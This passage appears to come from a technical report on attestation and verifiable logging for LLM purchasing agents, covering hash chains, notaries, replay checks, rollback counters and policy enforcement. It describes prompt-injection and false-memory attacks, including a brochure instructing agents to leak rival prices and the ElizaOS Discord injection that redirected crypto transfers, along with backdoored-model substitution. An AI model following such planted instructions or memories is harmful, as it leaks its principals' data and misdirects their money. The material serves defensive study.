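A missing answer is more dangerous than a refusal, because the order may have gone through before the connection failed. If the harness repeats it, the buyer could owe 18,800 euros for two orders that were each below the limit. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether the action took effect before retrying. The harness can also give each order a unique number, if the supplier's server ignores any order whose number it has already received.

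### What attestation adds

Attestation can show that the harness contains the chosen remedy. The supplier's engineers can check in the source code that every order carries a maximum total and that the harness uses the version number it read itself. A matching measurement then shows that the buyer's machine loaded that code. This helps only if the agent has no other way to order, such as through a browser.

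The quote doesn't show whether the price changed or whether the supplier's server checks the condition. Some servers ignore headers they do not support and would accept the order as if it had no condition. The builder can find out whether the server checks it by sending a test order with a deliberately wrong version and confirming that the server refuses it. The supplier could also attest its own server to show that the order-handling code includes the check.

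If the supplier offers neither conditional orders nor price holds, the buyer can only recheck the price before ordering, and attestation cannot prove that the order follows the recheck quickly. The cloud provider's hypervisor controls when the virtual machine runs, so it can pause the machine after the recheck and resume it once the price has changed. The harness could read a clock that the host cannot alter and abandon the order if too much time has passed since the recheck, but the network can still delay the order after it is sent.

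## Binding inputs, tool results and outputs to the attestation

Suppose the buyer and the supplier later disagree about the order for 1,000 connectors. The buyer claims its agent read a price of 9.40 euros, while the supplier claims its server had already returned 10.60. The attestation quote identifies the harness that placed the order, but it can't settle the dispute because the price arrived long after launch. The harness can cover such data by hashing each text as it arrives and putting the hash into the report data. The supplier still can't approve a text in advance, but it can check later whether someone has changed the record.

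### A chain of records

The harness keeps a log with one record eᵢ for each input, tool result and output. It also keeps a running hash c, which starts from the supplier's nonce and changes with every record:

c₀ = H(nonce)

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ || H(eᵢ))

This is the rule for extending a runtime register, except that the harness applies it in its own memory. The harness must record a text before giving it to the model, and an action before sending it. Otherwise a crash between sending an action and recording it could leave the action without a record.

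For the buyer's agent, three steps might look like this:

1. The supplier's server returns a price of 9.40 euros. The harness logs the answer and computes c₁.
2. The buyer's warehouse tool reports 1,200 connectors in stock. The harness logs the report and computes c₂.
3. The model orders 1,000 more anyway. The harness logs the order, computes c₃, obtains a quote and sends both to the supplier.

The report data in that quote holds one hash that covers the nonce, the connection's key and c₃.

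Weeks later, someone at the buyer changes the stock figure in the log from 1,200 to 200 to make the purchase look sensible. The toy rule from the example with the changed prompt (multiply by 7, add the new hash, keep the last two digits) shows the effect. The starting value is 31, and the hashes are 12 for the price, 35 for the original stock report, 64 for the altered one and 58 for the order.

| After record | Original log | Altered log |
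|---|---|---|
| Start | 31 | 31 |
| Price | 29 | 29 |
| Stock report | 38 | 67 |
| Order | 24 | 27 |

The quote commits to 24, so a verifier who recomputes the chain from the altered log gets 27 and rejects the log. The buyer can't obtain a quote for the altered log either, as long as the measured harness has no function for loading a chain from outside. To narrow down which record changed, the verifier also needs an intermediate value from before the alteration, such as a copy of c₁ that the supplier kept.

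Getting a quote at every step would add about a tenth of a second per step. The harness can instead create a signing key at startup, bind the public key to a single quote, and sign each new value of c with the signing key. In a similar ledger that Zhou built, adding a signed record took 0.448 milliseconds, and checking 100,000 records took 3.46 seconds. However, an intruder who copies the signing key can sign a false log.

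Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, points out that a hash chain alone does not prevent truncation or equivocation. The buyer can truncate the log by presenting only the first two records with a genuine signature on c₂, leaving out the order. It can equivocate by maintaining two chains and showing each party a different one. The supplier can catch some of this by checking that the log includes every message it exchanged with the buyer, and that each new chain value continues from the last one it saw.

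Zhou protects the content of each record by having both sender and receiver sign it, so the buyer could not later substitute a different price message for the one the supplier signed. But Zhou assumes that the ledger's operator leaves nothing out, and one missing record is enough to stop an investigator from tracing later outputs back to their source.

In 2005, Shi, Perrig and van Doorn proposed attesting data together with the code that produced it, in a system called BIND. For the buyer's agent, the chain ties the log to one harness. It doesn't cover text that the harness never records, so the supplier's engineers have to check in the source code that every path to the model and to the tools passes through the log.

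### Where a tool result came from

The chain establishes what the harness received, but the supplier may also want to know who sent it. A saved copy of an encrypted web connection is poor evidence of the sender. TLS lets the client confirm that it has reached the right server, but both ends then share the keys that protect the data, so the client could write a false answer and encrypt it exactly as the server would have.

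The source can solve this by signing its answers. If the supplier's server signs "9.40 euros, valid until noon", anyone can check the signature later, wherever the buyer's harness ran. This is the simplest method, but the source has to adopt it, and few websites sign their pages.

An operator can also run the tool server in a TEE and attest it. The counterpart then learns which program produced the answer, if it has a reference value for that program. For example, attestation can prove that a currency converter ran the published conversion code, but the exchange rate comes from elsewhere and needs separate evidence.

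If a source will do neither, a third party can vouch for the TLS session. One option is a TEE proxy, a program in a TEE that makes the connection and attests to what passed through it. Another is a notary, a separate party that holds part of the session's keys. The client and the notary must cooperate to complete the connection, so the client can't invent an answer, but only the client sees the plaintext. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, and the client can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as a password.

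The buyer's harness already runs in a TEE. If its measured code checks each server's certificate and logs the server's name with the answer, the harness does the same job as a TEE proxy, and a supplier that trusts the TEE gains little from a notary. A notary is more useful when the harness runs on an ordinary computer.

### VET and what its proofs cost

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) deals with that second case. It assumes a dishonest operator that runs the harness on its own machine and reaches the model and tools through APIs. In the paper's framework, VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), an Agent Identity Document lists the model and every tool, and specifies how to verify the answers from each, for instance with a particular notary's public key. The document's hash is the agent's identity.

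The agent collects a proof for each call it makes. A verifier checks each proof and then checks that the calls fit together, meaning that the tool result in one proof appears unchanged in the next request to the model. Grigor and colleagues show that the combined proof is sound only against attackers that every component proof can withstand.

They measured the time for one exchange, with a request of 500 bytes and a response of one kilobyte:

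| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The notary takes longer as the transcript grows, and the agent resends the whole conversation with each message. The paper describes the overhead as typically less than three times the direct call. That is true of first messages, but by the 32nd message four of the five models had exceeded that figure, and Mistral 3B took almost eight times as long as the direct call. For an agent that negotiates for an hour and places one order, a few extra seconds per message probably don't matter.

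Proofs of the model's computation itself are still far from practical at this scale. In the paper's comparison, a cryptographic proof for a network with 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds.

Grigor and colleagues built a demonstration trading agent that fetches public market data through a TEE proxy and calls its model through a notary. A trading decision took 5.80 seconds on average, compared with 4.20 seconds when a TEE proxy also handled the model calls. They accepted the delay because the notary never sees the agent's prompts and API credentials, whereas the proxy would have relied on its TEE to keep them secret.

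VET assumes that the notary is honest and that the API behaves as specified, and it doesn't prevent someone from reusing an old proof. The operator can also ask the model the same question ten times and publish only the answer it likes, with a valid proof. A measured harness that chains every call would expose this, because the log would include the nine rejected answers. If the operator conceals part of the prompt, the supplier can confirm that the model's API returned the answer, but can't rule out that the concealed part told the model what to answer.

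### Evidence from hosted models

*AEX* would replace the notary with a signature from the provider. It adds a field to the API's normal response. The field contains hashes of the request and the response, and a signature covering both. The proposal responds to an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. These services appeared in 187 research papers, and 45.83 percent of the endpoints the audit evaluated failed a test of whether they ran the claimed model.

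Intermediaries often change requests for harmless reasons, such as adding a tracking number, and a hash of the whole request would fail to match. The client can therefore exclude named fields from the hash or hash only named fields. In the second case, the hash also records which named fields were absent, so if the buyer's harness names the tool list field but sends no list, an intermediary can't add one unnoticed. An intermediary that the client trusts to rewrite requests signs a receipt with the hashes from before and after the change.

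Many APIs send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. *AEX* links the pieces in a chain that begins with the request:

chain₀ = H(tag || r || e)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ || Hᵢ)

Here r is the hash of the request, e is the hash of the request after any trusted rewriting, and Hᵢ is a hash of piece i and its position. Removing, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value. The last piece must carry a closing signature, so a client can also detect if the answer stops early.

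These signatures don't show which weights produced the answer or whether the provider added hidden prompts. *AEX* also does not claim to prove that an answer is true or that an accepted rewrite was reasonable. If the signer is dishonest, its signature proves only that it signed this request and this response. A provider has to adopt the scheme before anyone can use it. The paper's evidence comes from a prototype and local tests with a simulated provider.

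*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to protect part of the route without the provider's help. Many agents send their requests through a router, a service that forwards them to several providers and handles accounts and billing. The router decrypts each request and opens a new connection to the provider, so it can read the supplier's price list in the buyer's prompt. It can also rewrite the model's tool call on the way back, for example by changing the quantity in an order, and the harness would log the altered call as the model's answer.

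Their system, AEGIS, moves the part of the router that handles messages into a TEE and leaves accounts and billing on the ordinary host. A small client-side program verifies the TEE before sending any message text. The measured code forwards messages unchanged, and only to providers whose addresses are fixed in the measured image. This trusted code is 851 lines long, short enough for a client's engineers to read, and it adds about six milliseconds to a request.

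Xie and colleagues tested four attacks by a malicious router: rewriting a tool call, substituting a malicious software package, making either change only when a trigger appears, and collecting secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The host can still make a request fail, and it can see message lengths, timing and token counts. AEGIS also assumes that the provider and the model are honest. With AEGIS, the router no longer sees the supplier's price list, but the model provider still does.

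### Two drafts for records of agent actions

Auditors and counterparts could compare logs more easily if agents shared a format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one for the IETF. A record contains typed entries for user messages, model answers, tool calls, tool results, the model's visible reasoning and system events. Each entry can include a time and a contributor, and a signature protects the whole record. The authors derived the contents from eleven requirements they found across laws and security standards, and recommend keeping records for at least 12 months.

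A signature shows that the holder of a key approved the record and that nobody has changed it since. A dishonest harness can still sign a record of something that never happened, so a signature alone can't establish that the recorded behavior is the actual behavior. Slides for an IETF meeting nevertheless advertise the format as cryptographic proof of this.

Sokolov's draft is more careful about this. It describes an "action evidence package", a signed record of one action with hashes of the authority for it, the exact request and the outcome. The same software performs the action and writes the record, so the draft treats the record as a self-report until someone binds it to evidence from the platform. In its main example, which is close to the buyer's agent, a person allows an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The verifier appraises the machine, and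 the relying party separately checks that the payment was within the permission and that nobody has used the same action number before.

If the record contains only the hash of a quote, a forger can write a new record that includes the same hash. To prevent this, the hash of the outcome must also go into data that the quote's signature covers, as c₃ does in the buyer's report data. Even then, according to Sokolov, the binding does not turn a reported action into an independently observed fact. The buyer's record may list the order as successful, but whether it succeeded can be checked only on the supplier's server.

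Sokolov tried the platform part of this with Veraison, an open-source verifier, and a simulated TPM. The verifier accepted the correct state and rejected both a changed outcome and a quote with one altered byte. But it never compared the quote's nonce with the expected one, so it could have accepted an old quote as new. Builders who use an existing verifier should test it by replaying a quote from an earlier session.

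Neither draft is a standard. Sokolov submitted one as an individual, for information only, and asks the responsible working group whether the pattern needs a document at all. That draft's fifth revision dates from August 2026 and expires on February 19, 2027. Birkholz and colleagues published the first version of theirs in February 2026, which was due to expire on August 29, and replaced it with a second dated August 31. Theirs is also an individual draft, but it is intended to become a standard. IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* presents a further proposal, to carry these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations. A builder who adopts any of these formats now should store the version number with each record.

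### Recorded, authentic, true and harmless

An earlier section described a competitor's brochure with a hidden sentence telling purchasing agents to pass on other suppliers' prices. Suppose that the competitor signs the brochure, the harness verifies the signature, and the hash goes into the chain. Four properties of the brochure are then easy to confuse:

| Property | Meaning | The brochure | Suitable evidence |
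|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | The log holds the text the harness received | Yes | The chain and a quote |
| Authentic | The text came from the named source | Yes | A signature, an attested tool server or proof of a TLS session |
| True | Its statements are correct | The promised delivery times may be wrong | Independent information, such as past deliveries |
| Harmless | It won't lead the model to act against the buyer or the supplier | No | None of the methods in this section |

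A text can have any of these properties without the others. For example, an authentic web page with correct prices might contain a harmful instruction in a customer review. Proof of origin therefore does not prevent indirect prompt injection, but it does stop an outsider from planting an instruction under a trusted supplier's name, and it identifies the source whose text contained the instruction.

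Zhou says this explicitly about the ledger. In a public collection of test runs with NVIDIA's research assistant, all 2,596 security attacks succeeded when the assistant had no defenses. Zhou classifies injected tool results in these runs as "traced", meaning an investigator can find the step where the harmful text entered. By the time an investigator found that step, the buyer's agent would already have sent the prices.

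### Replaying the model

A complete log also lets a verifier check whether the declared model produced the recorded answers. The verifier reruns the model on a recorded input, with the same settings and random seed, and compares the new output with the recorded one. It must use the tool results from the log, because calling the tools again could return different results, such as new prices.

Zhou again measures similarity by the share of matching character positions. An output passes if the similarity is at least a threshold θ. Let p be the share of all prompts on which the agent's actual model would fail this comparison. If the verifier tests n independent prompts, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that they do all pass. A value of p for which this probability is below α is then hard to believe, which leaves

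ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

where ε is the upper limit on p and 1 − α is the level of confidence. With α = 0.05 and n = 100, the limit is 1 − 0.05^0.01 = 0.0295. The verifier can thus be 95 percent confident that the actual model differs noticeably from the declared one on at most about 3 percent of prompts. With 1,000 tests, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. Zhou's own table uses α = 0.01, which gives 4.5 percent for 100 tests.

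The mathematics is sound, but the result depends on conditions that are easy to miss.

The test prompts must be independent samples of the agent's real work, and the operator must not be able to recognize them or choose which ones the verifier checks. Sampling from a complete log afterward meets these requirements better than sending test questions.

Even an honest agent must pass every test. If randomness makes the declared model fail to match itself on 5 percent of prompts, the model has only a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. This is a serious problem for many hosted models. Across the nine models that Zhou tested, the best threshold for this measure was 0.146. Judging by the reported score, the rates of rejecting the right model and accepting a wrong one at that threshold still added up to about 43 percent. The bound is useful mainly for models that reproduce their answers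 almost exactly.

The limit also applies to how often the texts differ, but the supplier cares about how much harm the differences do. If a substituted model changes one digit in a 200-character order, the similarity is still 99.5 percent, and the output passes. A verifier should therefore compare the fields of a tool call exactly and use a similarity score only for free text. Tests can also miss rare misbehavior. A model that cheats on one prompt in 1,000 would pass 100 tests about 90 percent of the time.

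Within these limits, replay can work well for detecting a substituted model. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared their answers with those of the originals. Replay detected the substitution in at least 90 percent of trials in each of 357 test configurations, because the training had changed the wording of ordinary answers too. Zhou warns that other training methods might leave fewer traces.

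Replaying every answer takes at least as much computing as the original work, so most operators would check a sample. The verifier also needs access to the same version of the model, which a provider may have withdrawn, and it normally sees the prompts. For private prompts, Zhou offers a cryptographic proof that two texts are similar enough. Creating the proof takes 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters. It does not show that the declared model generated the second text, so the verifier still has to trust whoever ran the replay.

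Replaying the recorded input on the declared model can detect a substituted model, but probably not a poisoned input. If the buyer's operator secretly replaced the model, the declared model gives a different answer to the same input, and the comparison fails. If the declared model followed the instruction in the brochure, it will probably do so again in the replay, because the brochure is part of the recorded input. The outputs then match and the replay passes. The match confirms that the model processed its input faithfully, even though its message contained the supplier's prices.

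An investigator who suspects the brochure can also use the same log to run the model once with the brochure and once without it. If the prices appear only when the brochure is included, the brochure is the likely cause. If the model's answers vary between runs, the investigator would need to run each version several times before drawing that conclusion.

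## Protecting an agent's memory from replacement, rollback and copying

If the buyer's harness saved the brochure's instruction as a note, removing the brochure from the document collection would not remove the note.

Memory also makes agents with equal measurements behave differently over time. Suppose two offices each start a copy of the buyer's agent on Monday from the same image, prompt and tool definitions. By Friday, one copy's conversation history records that the supplier delivered late, while the other's records that its users accept late delivery for a lower price. Each copy also has its own vector store, a database that finds saved text by similarity of meaning, so the same message retrieves different passages. If the supplier now offers a discount for a later delivery date, one copy may accept and the other refuse, although their attestation quotes contain the same measurements.

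Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context from which an agent acts at time t as

cₜ = (pₜ, dₜ, k, hₜ)

where p is what users ask, d is outside data such as tool results, k is fixed knowledge and h is the interaction history. A loader can measure k at startup, but no verifier has a reference value for h after a week of conversations.

### What encryption stops

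The usual protection for saved data is sealing. Before the harness writes its state to the disk, it encrypts the state with a key that only a TEE with an approved measurement can obtain, either from the processor or from a key service. Authenticated encryption reveals any later change to the file, but that is only one of the four ways in which the buyer's memory can go wrong:

| Failure | Example | Does sealing stop it? |
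|---|---|---|
| False entry | A competitor's message leads the agent to note that the supplier's prices are public | No, because the harness seals the false note like any other |
| Altered data | The host changes the amount spent from 8,000 euros to 800 | Yes |
| Rollback | The host restores yesterday's file | No, because the old file is genuine |
| Fork | The host starts two copies of the agent from one file | No, because both have the approved measurement and get the key |

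If each file is sealed separately, the host could also combine today's notes with yesterday's spending record. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard solution, which is to combine the whole state into one digest and check whatever the program reads against it.

### Spending the same budget twice

The order limit in earlier sections applied to single orders. Suppose the supplier delivers on credit and also wants to limit the buyer's total spending for the month to 10,000 euros. The harness keeps the running total in its sealed state. On Monday evening the total is zero. On Tuesday the agent spends 8,000 euros, and the harness saves the new total. The host then stops the machine, restores Monday's file and restarts the machine. The harness decrypts the file, reads a total of zero and allows another 10,000 euros of orders, which can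 bring the real total to 18,000. After k such restores, the agent could have spent up to 10,000 × (k + 1) euros.

The supplier would see nothing wrong in the quote, because the code, prompt and settings are all the approved ones. An administrator could have the same effect on the total without meaning to, by restoring a backup after a disk failure.

While the machine is running, the harness can catch a replaced file by keeping the file's latest digest in protected memory, but a restart erases that memory. *Rollbaccine* (2025) points out that the restarted program can't tell a rollback from an ordinary crash. For example, a program might save the number of failed password attempts and refuse more after ten. An attacker who restores the old file after each attempt can keep guessing without limit. The runtime registers don't help either, because they return to zero at every restart.

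### Counters that only go up

The harness needs a small piece of memory that survives a restart and that the host can't set back. A monotonic counter is the simplest kind, because it can increase but never decrease. For each change, the harness does the following:

1. It increments the counter.
2. It seals the new state together with the counter's new value, and saves it.
3. It carries out the action, such as sending the order.
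4. After a restart, it compares the number in the saved state with the counter, and stops if they differ.

For the buyer's agent, with the counter at 41 on Monday evening, this gives:

| State loaded after a restart | Number in the state | Counter | Total in the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's, on Monday | 41 | 41 | 0 | Accepted |
| Tuesday's, on Tuesday | 42 | 42 | 8,000 | Accepted |
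| Monday's, on Tuesday | 41 | 42 | 0 | Refused |
| Tuesday's, after a power failure between steps 1 and 2 | 42 | 43 | 8,000 | Refused |

In the last row, nobody attacked the machine, but no saved state has the number 43, so the agent can never start again.

### Memoir

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir* (2011), solved this by replacing the number with a hash of the program's whole history. If rₙ is the nth request, the protected memory holds

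hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ || rₙ), with h₀ = 0

Each sealed state carries the value of h that led to it. To process a request, the host first writes the current state and the request to its disk. The protected program checks that the state is current, updates h in the protected memory, and only then executes the request. Finally, it returns the answer and the new sealed state, which the host saves.

If the power fails before the host saves the new state, the host resubmits the previous state and the last request. The program hashes the two together. If the result matches the value in protected memory, the request must be the one the program had already accepted, and repeating it is safe. For example, the host can't replace an interrupted order for 8,000 euros with a different order, because the hash wouldn't match.

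The program updates h before running the request because even an unfinished computation can leak information. If a password check takes longer for wrong passwords, an attacker can wait just long enough to learn the result and then cut the power. Without the early update, h would not record that attempt.

Memoir requires the program to be deterministic, so that a repeated request gives the same answer, but a language model usually isn't. If the model chose afresh after each crash, whoever controls the host could keep crashing the machine until the model made the choice they wanted. But Memoir passes the time of day to the program as part of the input, and a builder could pass in the model's output the same way. The protected program would then be a small ledger that receives "order for 8,000 euros" as a request, adds it to the total and answers yes or no. Each order would still need a unique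 number, as with lost answers. Parno and colleagues built a similar program, which answers statistical questions about a private database and deducts each answer from a privacy budget. An attacker who rolled the program back could use the same budget again.

On the test machine, rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to a request. Writing the request to disk took 43 of these, and updating the protected memory, which was in a security chip called a TPM, took the other 33. The memory was expected to survive only about 100,000 writes, so at one write a second it would wear out in less than 28 hours. An agent that placed ten orders a day and protected only its ledger could run for about 27 years, but one that saved a protected note every ten seconds would wear out the memory in about 12 days.

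A second version of Memoir extends a register in the TPM for each request and writes to the TPM's non-volatile memory only twice per startup. This saves 17 milliseconds and avoids nearly all of the wear on that memory. The register loses its value when the power goes off, so the machine needs a backup power supply that gives it time to save a summary before shutting down.

Both versions have a computer-checked safety proof with 5,816 steps. The proof assumes that the protected program has no bugs and that the attacker can't read the memory chips directly. The host can still refuse to run the agent.

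According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters that Intel offered on some processors for SGX, its older type of TEE, were too slow and restricted to be practical. *CRISP* uses a faster, longer-lasting counter built into a type of flash storage. A builder who rents a virtual machine may not be able to choose any of these counters. If the cloud provider offers a virtual TPM, the builder should find out where the TPM's state is stored, because a host that can restore an old copy of that state can also set back the TPM's counter.

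### Counters on several machines

A group of machines can keep the counter for one another, as several SGX processors do in *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017). When the buyer's harness changes its state, it sends the new counter value to the other machines and waits for confirmations. After a restart, it requests the latest value from them. If there are five other machines, all honest, and three must confirm each change, any three that respond later include at least one with the newest value.

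According to *ROTE*, an attacker can succeed only by resetting every participating platform to its initial state. This guarantee is strong if different organizations run the machines, but much weaker if they are all in the same data center and the same administrator can restart them. The supplier could run one of the helpers itself. Matetic and colleagues report an overhead of 1 to 2 milliseconds for each state update on a fast network. This figure isn't directly comparable with Memoir's because the hardware differs, and updates would take longer between machines in distant cities. The agent can't save anything when too few helpers are reachable.

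### Two agents from one state

A fork can break the spending limit without any old data. If the host starts two copies from Tuesday's state, each has 2,000 euros left to spend, and together they can spend 4,000.

Two copies of an agent can detect the duplication if they use the same counter. For example, the first copy to save a change moves the counter from 42 to 43. The second copy still holds 42, so it will find the mismatch and must stop if it checks the counter before every change, not only at startup. But *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that a hardware counter normally belongs to one machine. A copy on another machine would therefore use a different counter.

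The same problem arises when an operator moves an agent for legitimate reasons. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) gives an example in which a program moves to a new machine but its counter stays behind. The program had saved many versions of its state on the old machine, starting with version 1. The counter on the new machine stands at 1, which matches version 1, so the program accepts its oldest state as current.

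A safe move therefore needs a handover, as in Memoir's procedure for software upgrades. The old program verifies the new one, encrypts its state for the new one alone, and permanently stops accepting requests. To allow for crashes, when no handover is possible, a key service can grant one copy a lease to run until a set time, and start a replacement only after the lease expires. This relies on the old copy stopping on time, which a host that controls its clock might be able to prevent.

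### A record that the supplier keeps

The supplier doesn't have to rely on the buyer's hardware for all of this. For a limit on orders from this one supplier, it can simply add up its own sales. For state that it can't see, such as the buyer's spending elsewhere, it can store a reference point:

1. After each deal, the buyer's harness sends the supplier a signed pair: the number of its latest state and a hash of that state, with a random value mixed in as for private settings.
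2. The supplier keeps the newest pair.
3. At the next contact, the supplier sends the pair back together with its nonce.
4. If the harness finds that its own number is lower, someone has rolled it back, and it must stop. If the numbers are equal, the hashes must match. If its own number is higher, it must show from its chained records that its present state continues from the one the supplier knows.

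The supplier can trust the answer because the quote identifies the code that performs the check. The supplier may also detect a fork. If two copies continue from state 17 and both later deal with the supplier, it may receive two different hashes for state 18.

However, the supplier's record is only as recent as its last contact with the agent. If the buyer's agent dealt with the supplier on Monday and spent 8,000 euros with a competitor on Tuesday, the host can restore the state from just after Monday's deal, and the supplier's pair will still match. Two copies that each deal with a different supplier also go unnoticed unless the suppliers compare records. The buyer's bank would be a better place to keep the pair, if it agreed, because it sees every payment.

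### Experiments with false memories

None of these measures protects against a false entry that the harness itself saved. Patlan and colleagues tested such entries in ElizaOS, a framework for cryptocurrency agents whose bots managed more than $25 million in assets. ElizaOS kept one history for all users and platforms. In one test, an attacker sent the agent a Discord message that ended with a harmless question. The agent's visible reply addressed only that question, but the message entered the shared history. When another user later asked the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency, the agent sent it to the attacker.

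In a second test, the researchers wrote the false entry directly into the agent's database and again redirected a transfer. Sealing would have stopped this attack but not the first.

To measure the effect more broadly, they built CrAIBench, a set of simulated tasks such as trading tokens and voting on proposals. The main comparison used 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on four models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The same malicious instructions appeared either in data returned by a tool or in a summary presented as the agent's own past actions. The tool-data version also included the wording that had proved most persuasive in earlier tests, while the memory version had only a neutral introduction.

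The false memories still worked better than attacks through tool data with every model. Attacks through tool data almost never succeeded with Claude Sonnet 3.7, whereas false memories succeeded 55.1 percent of the time even with the strongest model tested. Warnings in the system prompt made attacks through tool data much less successful but helped much less against false memories. Some agents acted on a subtle false memory even though their prompt required them to ask the user before any financial transaction.

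Training the model helped more. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B on examples that included false memories, then tested it on 31 simpler tasks with 121 attacks. The number of successful attacks fell from 103 (85.1 percent) to 2 (1.7 percent). The agent did what the user wanted despite the attack in 85.1 percent of cases, up from 44.6 percent. The training examples also concerned blockchain actions, so the result may not carry over to a purchasing agent. If a harness uses a hosted model, attesting the harness can't prove that the model received such training.

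CrAIBench placed the false memory directly in the prompt, so the 55.1 percent figure describes what happens once an agent retrieves a false entry. It does not measure how often an attacker manages to plant one. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023) tested whether people could plant false claims in the memory of a chatbot that saved personal statements from its conversations. The researchers combined personal statements with false claims in 150 ways and checked what the chatbot stored. Every personal statement led it to save the false claim at least 60 percent of the time. An agent that chooses more carefully what to save would store false claims less often, but the buyer's agent has to save some of what its counterparts tell it, or its notes would be useless.

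### Working without memory, labeling it or clearing it

A stateless agent saves nothing between sessions, so there is no stored file to alter or restore. Each negotiation starts from the measured prompt and settings, and a false note from March can't carry over to May. However, the agent also loses useful information, such as which suppliers delivered late.

A stateless agent can't enforce a monthly limit on its own, because every new session starts with a total of zero, as if the host had rolled it back. Another system, such as the ordering system, has to keep the total. Statelessness also doesn't prevent the host from running the same negotiation many times. An opponent who controls the host could try a different opening offer in each run to find the highest price the agent accepts, then use the opening offer that led to that price in the real negotiation.

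An agent with labeled memory records where each entry came from and when. The harness can then keep notes from one supplier out of negotiations with another, or forbid an order that depends on an unverified note. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), a later paper on agents that browse the web, lists unverified history and weak isolation between memories among the flaws behind the ElizaOS result. Labels address both. They are less useful when the agent combines information. A comparison of five suppliers' offers must carry all five labels, and the agent can hardly use it if the harness follows the strictest one. But if the harness drops the labels, a false claim from one supplier can pass as the agent's own conclusion. Labels also don't protect against rollback or forks, since an old file has correct labels too.

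Clearing the agent's notes periodically limits how long a false note lasts, but it also erases whatever useful things the agent learned, and the attacker can plant the false note again. If the buyer clears the notes every Sunday, a false note lasts at most a week, or three and a half days on average if it arrives at a random time. Restoring an earlier copy keeps more, but someone has to know when the false note arrived. If it dates from March and the buyer finds it in May, the buyer has to restore a copy from before March and loses two months of genuine notes.

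Such a restore is itself a rollback, and the protections described above would block it. Burke and colleagues criticize earlier systems for treating every rollback as an attack, which prevents recovery from corruption or a wrong setting. Their system, Rebound, permits rollbacks that a policy authorizes and makes them auditable. For the buyer's agent, the policy should let an authorized person return the notes to an earlier version, but let nobody roll back the spending total, because the 8,000 euros remain spent. The builder therefore has to store the two separately, with a counter for each.

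## Attesting a policy that limits what the agent can do

The spending total is easier to protect than the rest of the buyer's memory because only the harness changes it and the rule for it is simple. The harness refuses any order that would take the total above 10,000 euros, whatever the agent's notes contain.

A builder can extend this idea to other actions by writing a policy enforcement point, which is code that every action must pass through and that can block an action regardless of the model's output. The builder measures this code instead of everything the model reads, so a counterpart can rely on the policy for any input, as with the order limit in the second section.

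### From program hashes to properties

This approach is older than language-model agents. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected that a hash identifies a program, but a remote party usually wants to know how the program behaves. They also noted that users install patches in many combinations. Ten independent patches give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of a program, and a verifier would need a reference value for each.

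They proposed attesting a trusted virtual machine instead, by which they meant a program that executes other programs, such as Java's runtime, and not a whole simulated computer. The verifier checks the virtual machine's hash, and the virtual machine checks or enforces properties of whatever it runs.

Their prototype controlled a file-sharing network in which members could lie, for example by announcing that another computer had a popular file so that requests would flood it. The remote party sent a small program that the virtual machine ran on every outgoing message. The program checked that any address a member announced was its own and that any file it offered existed. Members could use any client software whose messages passed these checks. Exchanging 5,000 messages took about 10 seconds with or without the checks. The researchers had no trusted hardware, so their evidence began with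 the operating system.

Haldar and colleagues also wanted the virtual machine to analyze a program's code before running it. Such analysis is hard to apply to a language model, because the model's weights have no types or functions for an analyzer to read. The message checker is easier to apply because it examines only what the program sends.

In the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, worried that companies would accept only a few mainstream configurations and shut out alternatives such as Linux. They proposed that a trusted third party examine a configuration S₀ and certify that it provides a property P:

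cert = Sign(sk, (S₀, P))

Here sk is the third party's private signing key. In the purchasing example, an auditor could read the buyer's harness and certify that it never places an order above 10,000 euros. The supplier would check for this property without reading the source code. After a patch, the auditor would certify the new hash for the same property, and the supplier would not have to change its policy. Sadeghi and Stüble also outlined a way for a machine to prove that its configuration has a valid certificate without revealing the configuration. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) later gave a protocol, and *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Sadeghi, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) gave a version that does not need the third party.

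A certificate's reliability depends on how well the auditor evaluated the harness. Sadeghi and Stüble did not settle how to evaluate properties, and thought it difficult, if not impossible, for a machine to derive them from its own configuration. They also noted that a property depends on the local policy as well as the software. If the auditor certifies that the harness enforces "a limit" and the buyer can set that limit to ten million euros, the certificate is of little use. If someone later finds a bug, the auditor has to revoke the certificate and the supplier has to learn of the revocation.

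### Conditions for a limit that holds

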